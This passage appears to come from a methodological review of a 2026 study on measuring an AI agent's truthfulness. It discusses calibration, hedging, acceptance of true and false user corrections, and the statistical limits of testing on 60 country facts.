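*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) came closer to measuring truthfulness. The study gave a language model with 0.5 billion parameters a claim record, expressions of doubt and rules for accepting corrections. It compared seven versions in 120 conversations about the capitals and continents of 60 countries. One version always answered confidently, another always hedged and a third had no record. About half of the users' corrections were deliberately false. The study did not train the model or give it a refutation bonus.

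Before using a real model, Cochinescu ran the test on a simulated one with known errors, and all five checks came out as expected. With the real model, only three of the seven checks specified in advance passed, and the software guaranteed the result of one of those three. A developer could likewise try the measures on scripted agents first, including one that plants errors, to make sure that the measures catch it.

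In one failed check, Cochinescu had predicted that the version without a record would contradict itself at least 3 percentage points more often than the versions with one. It contradicted itself on 2.9% of repeated questions, and the others never did. The gap was small because the model always chose its most likely words, so it usually repeated its answers, even though it got only 45 of 60 capitals right.

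The calibration measure was also misleading. It counted a plain statement as 90% confidence and a mild hedge as 60%. The version that always answered confidently was right about 90% of the time, so it appeared almost perfectly calibrated, even though it expressed the same confidence in its right and wrong answers. The full system scored much worse, partly because its mildly hedged answers were right 96.8% of the time rather than 60%.

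Cochinescu then added a measure of how often a right answer is worded more confidently than a wrong one. Always answering confidently scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the full system scored 0.65. When the system based its confidence only on the probability of the model's words, it scored 0.41. When it used agreement among repeated answers instead, it scored 0.66. A test of a self-refuting agent should include a measure like this alongside calibration.

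The full system answered fewer questions than the version that was always confident (83.3% compared with 92.5%), but a slightly larger share of its answers were right (92.4% compared with 90.6%). For every 100 questions, it gave about 77 right and 6 wrong answers, compared with 84 right and 9 wrong. It therefore lost about seven right answers to avoid between two and three wrong ones. Its hedging was more useful, since it gave only about two confident wrong answers per 100 questions.

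The results for corrections depend on which claims are counted. The system passed the test by accepting 87.5% of true corrections and 42.0% of false ones. But these rates include corrections about facts that weren't yet in its record, which it accepted automatically. When a correction contradicted a stored claim, the system accepted 12 of 27 true ones (44.4%) and 19 of 131 false ones (14.5%). A developer should therefore calculate recovery and harm rates only from claims that the agent had already made.

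The evidence is also weaker than 120 conversations would suggest, because they all use the same 60 facts. When Cochinescu calculated the uncertainty from the facts instead of the conversations, the interval around the score of 0.66 widened from 0.60–0.73 to 0.45–0.89, which includes the score expected by chance. More conversations about the same countries would barely narrow the interval, so the hidden questions need to cover many different facts.
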